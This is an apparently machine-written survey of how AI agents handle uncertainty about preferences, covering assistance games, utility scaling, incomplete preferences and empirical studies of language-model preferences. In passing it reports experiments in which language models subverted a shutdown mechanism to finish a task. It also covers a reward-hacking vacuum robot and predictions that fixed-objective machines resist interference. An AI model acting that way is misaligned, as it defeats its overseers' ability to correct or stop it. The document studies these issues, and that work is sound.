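# How AI agents should act when preferences are uncertain: their own, their users' and other agents'

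## What preference uncertainty is and whose preferences are in question

Preference uncertainty means not knowing which ranking of outcomes to act on, whether the ranking is one's own or someone else's. Economists and game theorists studied it for decades as a feature of human decisions. In artificial intelligence it has become a design question, because some researchers hold that a system unsure of what people want will be easier to correct and switch off than one that is sure. The main question of the subject is whether, and under what conditions, they are right.

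Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to book her a trip to a conference in Lisbon, "something reasonable". The assistant finds a flight at six in the morning for €120 and another at eleven for €200. For the room, it must negotiate with a hotel's sales software, whose opening price is €180 a night.

The assistant does not know whether this traveller would get up at four to save €80. It also does not know the lowest price the hotel's software will accept, or whether the hotel cares more about the price or about filling a second night. The assistant's own objective is also uncertain. The company that built it told it to find the lowest total price, but perhaps it should aim instead for what the traveller would choose, or what her employer, who pays, would choose.

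The traveller is the assistant's *principal*, the person on whose behalf it acts. The hotel's software is a *counterpart*, which the assistant deals with but does not serve. (The word "agent" can be confusing here, because in economics it implies acting for somebody, while in AI it covers anything that perceives and acts.) *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction, calling coordination between a person and her machine a "vertical" problem and coordination between two or more principals a "horizontal" one. The travel assistant faces both problems at once.

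Principals and counterparts need separate treatment because they have different incentives to reveal their preferences. A traveller gains if her assistant learns what she likes, but a hotel may lose if the assistant learns what the hotel wants. Dafoe and colleagues note that parties with conflicting interests may therefore misrepresent their preferences. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), a study of negotiation between language models, gave some negotiators over a car a list of the other side's inferred preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible, and advised them to treat whatever was critical to the opponent as leverage. The opponent would benefit if its own assistant had the same list.

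An agent can also have both relations in a single task. In one game in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), two players divide 100 dollars. In one condition, the first player's agent does not see her payoffs. Its instructions are to ask her before making or accepting any proposal, and not to guess at values she has not disclosed. It may also ask the other party about their preferences while bargaining for her.

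### Utility, belief and type

A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Say the assistant considers two possibilities. The traveller may be thrifty, or she may value her sleep. Game theorists call a player's private information, here her preferences, her *type*. With invented numbers, the utilities are:

| Traveller's type | 6 am flight, €120 | 11 am flight, €200 |
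|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 10 | 4 |
| Values sleep | 2 | 9 |

If the assistant thinks the two types equally likely, it can weigh each utility by the probability of the type and add up. The result is the *expected utility* of an action a:

EU(a) = Σ P(θ) · U(a; θ)

where θ (theta) stands for the type. The early flight scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 and the late one 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.5, so the assistant would book the late flight.

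Now the traveller asks whether there is anything cheaper. Suppose a thrifty person would ask this with probability 0.8 and a lover of sleep with probability 0.2. *Bayesian updating* multiplies each type's prior probability by the probability of the observation under that type, then rescales the results to add up to one. The probability of "thrifty" rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The early flight now scores 8.4 and the late one 5, so the assistant switches to the early flight, although neither the flights nor the traveller has changed.

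Preference uncertainty differs from ordinary uncertainty about the world. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) illustrates the classical theory, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, with a customer-service decision. A retailer's employee can refund a customer at once, refuse, or ask for the product back and inspect it. The employee doesn't know whether the product is defective or whether the customer is lying, but does know how good each result would be for the company. In the theory's terms, the employee assigns probabilities to the possible facts and already knows the utilities of the results. Under preference uncertainty, the utilities themselves are uncertain. For example, an assistant could be certain that the early flight will be on time and still not know whether the user would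 want to take it.

### The trouble with a fixed objective

Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, describes a standard model of AI in which people define an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this model increasingly successful. He objects, however, that outside chess and laboratory settings people can seldom write down their objectives completely and correctly.

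King Midas got exactly what he asked for, but it wasn't what he wanted. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an older example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot's best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

Leaving a preference out of an agent's objective can do as much damage as getting one wrong. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, proves that under fairly general conditions, pursuing any fixed, incomplete objective leads to arbitrarily large losses for the person it should serve. The person cares about several attributes, each with diminishing returns and all drawing on shared resources. An optimiser that scores only some of these attributes keeps moving resources out of the others, long after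 the gains have become trivial. Told to minimise price, the travel assistant will give up the direct connection, the refundable ticket and the hotel within walking distance, because nothing in the system represents their value. It may make the traveller wait four hours in an airport to save the last five euros.

Hadfield-Menell argues that greater ability makes this worse, because people give more capable systems more important tasks and those systems are better at finding the gap between the stated goal and the intended one. Russell predicts that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective will acquire resources and defend itself against interference, because interference threatens the objective. If he is right, someone who notices a mistake in the objective may be too late to fix it.

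### Russell's three principles

Russell's alternative, from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, consists of three principles:

1. The machine has one objective only, which is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its information about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

An earlier version, in Scientific American, used "values" where the book uses "preferences", and added that such a machine would pursue only our ends and would lack any "innate desire to protect itself". The machine could still protect itself in order to complete a task because, as Russell says in a line quoted by Benavoli and colleagues, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The second principle is supposed to keep the machine from overriding the person who gave it the task.

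Uncertainty alone does not do this. An assistant that gives each type of traveller a probability of one half, and cannot learn more, behaves exactly like one that is certain the flights are worth 6 and 6.5. Russell makes the general point that if no further evidence about the objective can arrive, one can average over the uncertainty and use a fixed objective. This fails when evidence can still arrive. If the traveller will answer a question truthfully, the assistant can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5 by asking first, compared with 6.5 by booking now. An assistant that kept only the averages would have no reason to ask. The second principle therefore needs the third while the machine is running, as well as during its development.

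Russell claims two safety results for machines built this way. First, given certain assumptions about the machine's starting beliefs, it has non-negative value to people. Second, it has a non-negative incentive to let them switch it off. The second result comes from the off-switch game, a small model of a machine that can act, do nothing or defer to a human. A non-negative incentive can be zero, and much of the later argument is about when it is greater than zero.

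### The assistance game

An *assistance game* turns the principles into mathematics. It has two players, a human H and a robot R (the "robot" may be any AI system), who receive the same reward. Only the human knows what the reward depends on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, define it by the following parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the travel scene |
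|---|---|---|
| S | possible states of the world | fares on sale, the hotel's latest offer |
| A<sup>H</sup>, A<sup>R</sup> | actions open to the human and the robot | she answers or objects; the assistant searches, asks, books |
| T | probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | whether the cheap fare survives another hour |
| Θ | possible values of the hidden parameter θ | thrifty, values sleep |
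| r(s, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>; θ) | the shared reward | how well the trip suits her |
| P<sub>0</sub> | starting probabilities of states and of θ | even odds on the two types |
| γ | discount factor between 0 and 1 | how much a later benefit counts against one now |

Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P<sub>0</sub>. Both players know P<sub>0</sub>, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, act, and see each other's action. The robot can base its choices on the whole history of states and actions. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σ γ<sup>t</sup> r<sub>t</sub>].

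The model relies on the strong assumption that both players know the starting probabilities. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that this lets either player work out what the robot believes after any sequence of events, given the human's policy. The human can therefore choose her actions partly based on how the robot will interpret them.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. She first makes two items, in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. If the robot sees two staples, it infers that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. The expected worth of 90 staples is then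 75, compared with 50 for the even mix, so the robot makes staples.

Working alone, a person with θ = 0.48 would make two staples, worth 1.04 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make ninety more, worth 46.8 to her, whereas if she makes one of each, it will make fifty of both, worth 50. She therefore does better by giving up 0.04 on her own work so that the robot learns what she values. The shared reward is enough to make her teach the robot, without any rule requiring it. A robot that assumes each of her actions is her best choice in isolation will therefore misread her.

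Assistance games differ in what each player observes and in the size of Θ. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a repeated game in which θ, which may be "a preference, type, or objective", can change from round to round. The assistant sees each round's reward but not what another action would have earned. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, report that earlier small-scale work had around ten or fewer possible parameters, while their own game of building houses in Minecraft has more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals.

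Θ has to contain something close to the true preferences, however large it is. Hadfield-Menell describes a coffee robot whose owner keeps a weekly calorie budget and sometimes picks a lighter drink because of it. The robot's model leaves out calories but allows for the owner making mistakes, so over time the robot concludes that the lighter drinks are mistakes and serves only rich ones. It began uncertain and learned from behaviour, as Russell's principles require, but still ended up confidently overriding its owner.

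### When the agent's objective and the principal's preferences are one unknown

In an assistance game, the robot's doubt about its own objective is the same problem as its doubt about the human's preferences, although the two seemed separate in the travel scene. The robot's payoff is the human's reward, so whatever it does not know about her preferences it does not know about its own objective. It does not have to share her tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that a robot that sees its owner reach for coffee every morning should bring coffee, but should not come to want coffee itself. The instruction "get her what she prefers" is fixed and known, but the robot does not fully know what she prefers. Mathematically, θ is one more hidden fact about the world, and the robot must act well without seeing the whole state.

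An agent with aims of its own can be certain of its objective and still uncertain about its user's preferences. Economists study such differences in aims as the principal–agent problem, in which an employer must use incentives to work around an employee's own desires. Suppose the travel assistant earns a commission on hotel rooms and is built to maximise it. It may be unsure what the traveller wants and study her closely, but it uses what it learns to sell her a room. It considers her preferences only as it would the hotel's, to earn more commission. An agent's uncertainty about a person's preferences therefore protects that person only if the agent's objective is to serve her.

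Russell sets aside the case of the employee because a robot has no interests of its own, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that misalignment in AI arises entirely from what the machine does not know about the right reward. Both claims are true of the machine in the model because the model assumes them, but they need checking for systems that acquire their behaviour in training. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, among them GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Attachment to the assigned task would explain this even if the systems had no interests of their own, but an agent attached to its task in this way is not treating its instructions as uncertain evidence of what people want.

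### Where the idea came from

Russell finds it odd that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine cannot be certain about the world, yet mostly went on treating its objective as known. Other fields had already studied uncertainty about preferences. In papers of 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi showed how to analyse games whose players do not know one another's payoffs, by having chance assign each player a type from probabilities that everybody knows. The assistance game begins the same way. In the 1970s the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot wrote about "adaptive utility", in which a decision-maker is unsure of her own utility function and revises it by Bayes' rule as she experiences what she has chosen. The idea reached AI around 2000 as preference elicitation. Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr had a program assign probabilities to a user's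 possible utility functions and choose questions by how much the answers would improve the final decision. In the same year, Andrew Ng and Russell set out inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Alan Fern and colleagues came close to the assistance game in 2014 with an assistant that helps towards a hidden goal, but they treated the human as part of the assistant's environment. Two years later, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player who has her own reason to want the assistant to understand her.

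## Representing uncertainty about the agent's own objective

In an assistance game, the designer has the robot represent doubt about its objective by giving each possible θ a probability. An agent can instead keep a set of candidate utility functions without any view on how likely each one is, or it can give extra weight to the candidates under which an action would turn out badly. These approaches can lead to different actions even when the candidates are the same, and each has drawbacks.

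### Averaging, and why learning matters

The travel assistant averaged utilities over the traveller's possible types, and an agent can do the same with candidates for its own objective. If the candidates are U<sub>1</sub>, …, U<sub>n</sub>, with probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>n</sub>, their weighted average Σ p<sub>i</sub>U<sub>i</sub> is itself a utility function. As with the flights, an agent that can learn nothing more behaves as if it were certain of this average. This is true even when its actions are gambles, because a gamble's score under each candidate is an average over the possible results, and the order of the two averages doesn't matter.

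Waiting has value when the agent can still learn about its objective. Suppose the objective is uncertain between two hypotheses, A and B. Under A, which has probability 0.7, option x is worth 1 and option y is worth 0. Under B, which has probability 0.3, the values are reversed. An agent that chooses now picks x, for an expected value of 0.7. If it can wait until it knows which hypothesis is right, it gets 1 in either case, so waiting is worth 0.3.

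In Cyert and DeGroot's adaptive utility, a person learns what she likes by trying things rather than by waiting. Suppose a diner knows that her usual dish is worth 6 and thinks a new dish is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. For a single meal, she should order the usual, since the new dish is worth only 5 on average. If she will eat there twice, she should try the new dish first. She can then order it again if it was worth 10 or return to the usual for 6, so she expects 8 from the second meal. Her expected total is 13, compared with 12 from ordering the usual twice.

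David Kreps showed in 1979 that a taste for keeping options open can reveal the same kind of uncertainty. A person who usually prefers fish to steak may still book the restaurant that serves both. If her rankings of menus meet certain consistency conditions, she behaves as if she gave each menu M the value

V(M) = Σ p<sub>i</sub> · max<sub>a∈M</sub> U<sub>i</sub>(a)

which assumes that she will find out what she feels like and then order the best thing available. In the example with x and y, the menu containing both is worth 1 and the menu containing only x is worth 0.7, so the agent should pay up to 0.3 to avoid committing itself. An agent that would never pay anything for this is either sure of its objective or sure that it will learn nothing more about it in time.

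Kreps's formula depends only on the products p<sub>i</sub>U<sub>i</sub>, so we cannot infer a hypothesis's probability separately from the size of its utilities by observing choices among menus. This is a problem for averaging over hypotheses in general.

### The problem of scale

Utilities have no natural unit. Multiplying all of B's scores by three leaves every preference under B as it was, including preferences between gambles. But it changes the average:

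| | Score of x | Score of y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B in its original units | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | x |
| B's units tripled | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | y |

Any multiplier above 7/3 switches the choice. Tripling the units has the same effect on the choice as raising B's probability from 0.3 to about 0.56. It also raises the value of waiting from 0.3 to 0.7, so an arbitrary unit can determine whether the agent asks a question. The travel assistant had the same problem. At even odds, the late flight scored 6.5 and the early flight 6, but doubling all the thrifty type's scores gives the early flight 11 and the late flight 8.5.

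More data about a person's choices may not determine the units of their utility function. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a robot learns how much butter a woman likes in her risotto by observing which of two recipes she chooses. After thirty comparisons, the robot's estimate reproduces her preferences, but the utilities it assigns still differ from hers, because any utility function that ranks the recipes in the same order would have led to the same choices.

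Money is an imperfect common unit for comparing the hypotheses. An agent could estimate what the traveller would pay for a later flight under each one, but a euro matters more to a thrifty person, so the same amount can reflect different strengths of preference. Language models are also an unreliable source for such estimates. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. The difference between two of these amounts should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping one item for the other. Ford and colleagues found large, persistent inconsistencies and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the judgments.

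Philosophers encountered the scale problem in work on moral uncertainty, which asks how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is correct. A theory that counts welfare and a theory that counts broken promises do not come with a shared unit of wrongness. The philosophers' remedies also work for an AI agent's candidate objectives, though they have drawbacks.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend variance normalisation, which rescales each utility function so that its scores vary equally across the available options. With only x and y available, the better option under each hypothesis scores +1 after rescaling and the other −1, whatever the original units, and the agent chooses x. But the result depends on which options are included. Adding an option z that scores −10 under A and 0.5 under B widens A's range so much that rescaling leaves little difference between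 x and y under A. The averages become 0.20 for x, 0.79 for y and −0.99 for z, so adding z makes the agent switch from x to y, even though it would never choose z. Normalising also gives a hypothesis under which little is at stake as much influence as one under which a lot is at stake.

MacAskill has also proposed treating the hypotheses as voters. In a Borda count, an option earns points for every other option it beats under a hypothesis, weighted by the hypothesis's probability. This avoids comparing units across hypotheses, but it ignores the intensity of preferences. A hypothesis under which x would be a catastrophe counts no more than an equally probable one under which x would be slightly disappointing. Irrelevant options can still change the result. If we add two options that rank below both x and y under A, but between y and x under B, then y beats x by 2.3 points to 2.1. An agent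 using this method also can't estimate how much it would gain from further information, so it can't tell whether a question is worth asking.

Bargaining models, which Hilary Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have studied, treat the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. The Nash solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, maximises

(U<sub>A</sub> − d<sub>A</sub>)<sup>0.7</sup> × (U<sub>B</sub> − d<sub>B</sub>)<sup>0.3</sup>

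where d<sub>A</sub> and d<sub>B</sub> are what each party gets if the talks fail. Tripling B's units multiplies this product by the same amount for every option, so the choice stays the same. If both d's are zero and only x and y are available, the agent should choose x with probability 0.7 and y with probability 0.3. If it cannot randomise, it should take any compromise that is worth something under both hypotheses, even 0.1, because x and y each make the product zero. That seems a bad bargain, and it comes from the choice of zero as the point of disagreement. It is hard to say what else the point should be, since no fact about the agent's objective determines what a hypothesis "gets" when negotiations break down.

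Someone has to put the rewards for different objectives on a common scale, and in an assistance game the designer does this by writing down the reward for each θ. A designer who scores trips for thrifty and sleep-loving travellers also decides, perhaps without noticing, how much a good trip for one type counts relative to a good trip for the other.

### Leaving some options unranked

An agent can represent uncertainty about its objective as a set of utility functions, without assigning them probabilities. It prefers one option to another only if the first is at least as good under every function in the set and better under at least one. When the functions disagree about which of two options is better, the agent has no preference between the two, so its preferences are *incomplete*.

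Leaving a pair unranked differs from treating the two options as equally good. If x and y were equally good, any small improvement to x would make it better than y. Suppose x scores 1 under hypothesis A and 0 under B, y scores 0 and 1, and the agent leaves them unranked. An improved option x⁺ that is worth 0.1 more than x under both hypotheses scores 1.1 and 0.1. The agent prefers x⁺ to x but still cannot rank x⁺ against y.

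An agent with incomplete preferences needs a rule for what it may choose, and Benavoli and colleagues define two. Under *maximality*, an option is permissible if the agent prefers no other available option to it. Under *E-admissibility*, an option is permissible if it is the best one according to at least one function in the set. The rules differ over a compromise, here a new z that is worth 0.4 under both hypotheses:

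| Option | Under A | Under B | Maximal | E-admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| y | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| z | 0.4 | 0.4 | yes | no |

The compromise, z, is maximal because it beats x under B and beats y under A. It is not E-admissible because neither function ranks it highest. It would still not be E-admissible if the set included weighted averages of A and B, since either x or y scores at least 0.5 on any weighting. If A and B are rival accounts of what a person wants, z is the option that gives her something in either case, but an agent that chooses only E-admissible options would never choose it. Both rules satisfy path independence, which means that when there are finitely many options, the agent can narrow down a long list in stages and end up with the same permissible options as if it had considered the whole list at once.

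A person's preferences may be incomplete because she has several utility functions or cannot tell two similar options apart. This affects the data that developers use to train language models, because annotators usually have to pick the better of two answers. In their paper on incomplete preferences, Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who must choose between options she cannot rank will look irrational to a machine that learns from her choices. She may pick at random and give the opposite answer next time, which the machine treats as a mistake.

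Incomplete preferences can also lead an agent into a bad sequence of choices. An agent holding x⁺ may swap it for y, and then swap y for x, because it does not rank y against either of them. It ends up with x, which is worse than x⁺ under both hypotheses. The agent can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already given up, but then it has to remember what it gave up. Some researchers tolerate this requirement because they hope to use incomplete preferences to make agents accept shutdown.

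### Giving more weight to bad cases

The most cautious rule, *maximin*, chooses the option whose worst score is highest. In the table this is z, which is worth 0.4 whichever hypothesis is right, while x and y could each be worth 0. Maximin therefore requires choosing z, even though E-admissibility rules it out.

A milder rule mixes the average with the worst case and scores each option as

(1 − α) × average + α × worst

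where α, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of caution. With the original probabilities, the averages are 0.7 for x, 0.3 for y and 0.4 for z. The agent chooses x if α is below 3/7 and z if it is above.

Cautious rules make the scale problem worse, because they compare how good an option is under one hypothesis with how good it is under another. Adding 5 to all of B's scores changes neither B's preferences nor which option has the highest average. But the worst scores of x, y and z become 1, 0 and 0.4, so maximin now selects x. The agent can instead minimise the largest *regret*, which is an option's shortfall from the best option under each hypothesis. Regret does not depend on the zero point, but it still depends on the units, so tripling B's original scores changes the agent's choice from z to y.

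A maximin agent also ignores probabilities, so the most pessimistic hypothesis in its set determines what it does, however unlikely that hypothesis is. If the set is large enough, almost every action will look harmful under at least one hypothesis, and the agent will do nothing. This may be tolerable in an assistant that books flights, but much less so in a system that monitors a hospital patient, where doing nothing may be the most dangerous option.

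### The objection that no correct objective exists

All these methods assume that some utility function, or set of them, is the right one. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) rejects this assumption for single utility functions, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy are often incommensurable, meaning that no common measure ranks them. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so if Berlin is right, none can represent human values completely. An agent that gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3 is then choosing weights for two utility functions that are both wrong. More evidence would not help, because "there is no right weighting to know", Spizzirri writes.

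Spizzirri's example is a content moderation system that has to balance free expression, user safety, cultural sensitivity and factual accuracy. Engineers usually give each value a weight and add up the weighted scores. On Berlin's view, the weights are arbitrary and hide a real conflict between the values.

Spizzirri argues that incomplete preferences only postpone the difficulty, even though they need no common measure and so seem to answer the objection. The system can keep a list of options that no other option beats, but it eventually has to choose one. It must then use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily (which, he says, abandons the claim to be aligned) or ask a person every time, which is impractical on a large scale.

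The arbitrary choice is easier to defend than he allows. If two options truly cannot be ranked, an agent that picks either one has not gone against any comparison that people would endorse. The agent also still has plenty to be uncertain about, because many options are worse than some alternative on every value at stake, and it has to find out which ones. It can assign probabilities to rankings with gaps in them as well as to complete ones. It needs to ask a person only when the unranked options differ in a way that matters.

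This reply works better for one decision than for millions. Little depends on one human moderator's arbitrary choice between safety and expression, but a single model that makes the same choice on ten million posts has in effect set a policy, and the people subject to it may reasonably want a say. Spizzirri also attributes the problem to specifications that stop updating. He includes assistance games in this criticism because they assume that the human has a utility function, and an agent that makes this assumption cannot learn that it is false.

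### Do language models have stable preferences of their own?

Training gives a language model tendencies to choose some things over others, not an explicit list of candidate utility functions. Researchers then try to establish whether these tendencies amount to preferences. Later work most often tests *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. According to the summary by Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), the study had 23 models make pairwise choices among 500 outcomes described in text and fitted a utility function, with some noise, to each model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that the models were highly coherent and that coherence improved with scale.

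In that study the models only had to name the outcome they preferred. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made twenty models carry out what they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between a batch of work and one twice as long, such as converting 10 temperatures or 20, or writing 10 crossword clues or 20. In another, it chose which of two questions to answer, over 900 pairs. In a third, it chose between professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations, and began work on the one it chose.

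For the same length of output, the models were usually more likely to pick the shorter batch if the work was tedious. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. To measure coherence, Wang and colleagues counted cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. More capable models had fewer cycles on the question task, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of this result comes from models that tend to pick options by their position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for the professional tasks, where it was no longer statistically significant.

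Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that one can fit a utility function to almost any fixed set of choices. They argue that a better test is whether the function predicts new choices. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used versions of each at seven levels of desirability. Each model then compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative, so it should never pick the outcome less often as the outcome improves.

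Over 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the seven-step sequences met this standard. The lowest figure was 10.1%, for a model with no training beyond the initial stage of predicting text, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. The models did recognise the improvements, because when they saw two versions of the same outcome side by side they picked the better one about 97% of the time. Greater size did not reliably help, but reasoning before answering did, at least in the GPT-5.4 family:

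| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict because a single small reversal in six steps counts as a failure, and most sequences do show a significant trend in the expected order. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the different versions of each outcome, which may have helped it get the highest score. But random errors would not explain why failures are more common on some topics. With reasoning on, 89% of sequences about life and species passed, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training texts. Another possible explanation is that the models' preferences are incomplete. A model with no ranking between a gain in personal freedom and some unrelated benefit still has to choose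 one, and its choices need not form a pattern.

The two studies therefore reach different conclusions about whether more capable models are more coherent, partly because they measure different things. A model can rank a fixed list with few cycles and still respond erratically when the items improve.

Trhlik and colleagues tested whether models' preferences stay the same when the task changes. Five models chose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least one pair of contexts, and the ratios between utilities changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. A change of that size would be enough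 to reverse the decision in the example with x and y, where any multiplier above 7/3 does so. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its guess about what the user expects. A model drafting a Reddit post may be choosing as a Reddit user would. Either way, this instability is different from the uncertainty that Russell wants machines to have. A model whose ranking depends on what it is writing may still have a definite ranking each time, and the changes between contexts give it no reason to ask a question or wait for an answer.

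Evidence on whether these preferences affect other behaviour is also mixed. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes they had ranked highly as a reward for good work. The models did no better than when they were offered outcomes they disliked, or nothing, although directly asking them to try harder did change the quality of their work. By contrast, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task earned a donation, how long models kept working depended on who would receive the money. The results may be compatible, since effort can affect how long a model works without affecting the quality of what it writes.

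*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from models' answers with the models' choices in the final round of several games, when they no longer have to plan ahead. The estimates were most consistently wrong about how much a model valued the money it won for itself. The errors for the partner's winnings and environmental outcomes varied by game and model.

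### Can models describe their own preferences?

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses with its decisions in concrete scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that these scenarios, such as controlling a runaway trolley, were still hypothetical, so the study compared two kinds of statement.

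Researchers can more easily check a model's report of how it makes choices if they know the right answer in advance. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of fictional characters. Each character's preferences were a set of random weights, so a model could not guess them from common sense. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), which uses the same kind of design, gives the example of Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine, with one weight for noise and another for price. In the 2025 study, the models' reports correlated with the weights that actually drove their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved the models' reports of weights that nobody had trained into them, from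 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts the correlations but questions what they mean. Training might have given the models a stored fact about their preferences, which they later retrieve, without giving them any ability to observe how they make decisions. This may not matter to someone who only wants an accurate report, unless the preferences later change and the stored fact does not.

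Models did worse in a study of medical decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four models cases of possible heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. For each case they asked for the probability p of illness and, separately, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If c<sub>FP</sub> is the cost of a false alarm, c<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a missed illness and c<sub>defer</sub> the cost of deferring, the expected costs are:

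- diagnose: (1 − p) · c<sub>FP</sub>
- rule out: p · c<sub>FN</sub>
- defer: c<sub>defer</sub>

Yamin and colleagues estimated which relative costs best explained each model's decisions, then asked the models what costs they were using. The models generally overstated how much worse they treated a missed illness than a false alarm. Their stated costs predicted between 24% and 58% of their decisions, depending on the model, while the estimated costs predicted between 61% and 82%. The estimates had an advantage because they were derived from those same decisions. But the costs stated by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning predicted only 24% of its decisions, fewer than choosing at random among the three actions would have.

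Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, though often too far or not far enough. GPT-5's decisions moved the wrong way in one setting in eight with high reasoning and one in four with minimal reasoning.

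## Learning a person's preferences from what they do and say

An assistant can estimate a person's preferences from her decisions. Researchers did something similar with language models, using the models' diagnoses to estimate how they weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. The assistant needs a prior probability for each set of preferences the person might have, a model of how people with those preferences choose, and some of her choices. Most of the difficulty lies in modeling how people choose, because a choice is weak evidence of what someone wants unless the assistant knows how good she is at getting it.

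### The Boltzmann rule

Most models of choice assume *bounded rationality*, which means that people usually choose what they prefer but sometimes make mistakes. In the most common one, the Boltzmann rule, a person with preferences θ chooses option a with probability

P(a | θ) = e<sup>βU(a; θ)</sup> / Σ<sub>b</sub> e<sup>βU(b; θ)</sup>

The sum runs over all the options, so the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how reliably she picks the better options. If β is zero she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best.

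Suppose the traveller can stay next to the conference hall or by the river. The assistant thinks it equally likely that the conference hotel is worth 2 units more to her than the river hotel and that it is worth 2 units less. She books the conference hotel. With two options, the rule gives a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−βd</sup>) to an option that is better by d, so the update looks like this:

| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
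|---|---|---|
| Probability of this booking if the conference hotel is better by 2 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Probability of this booking if it is worse by 2 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Posterior probability that she prefers the conference hotel | 0.88 | 0.55 |

If the assistant thinks she chooses carefully, one booking nearly settles the matter. If it thinks she chooses carelessly, it has learned almost nothing.

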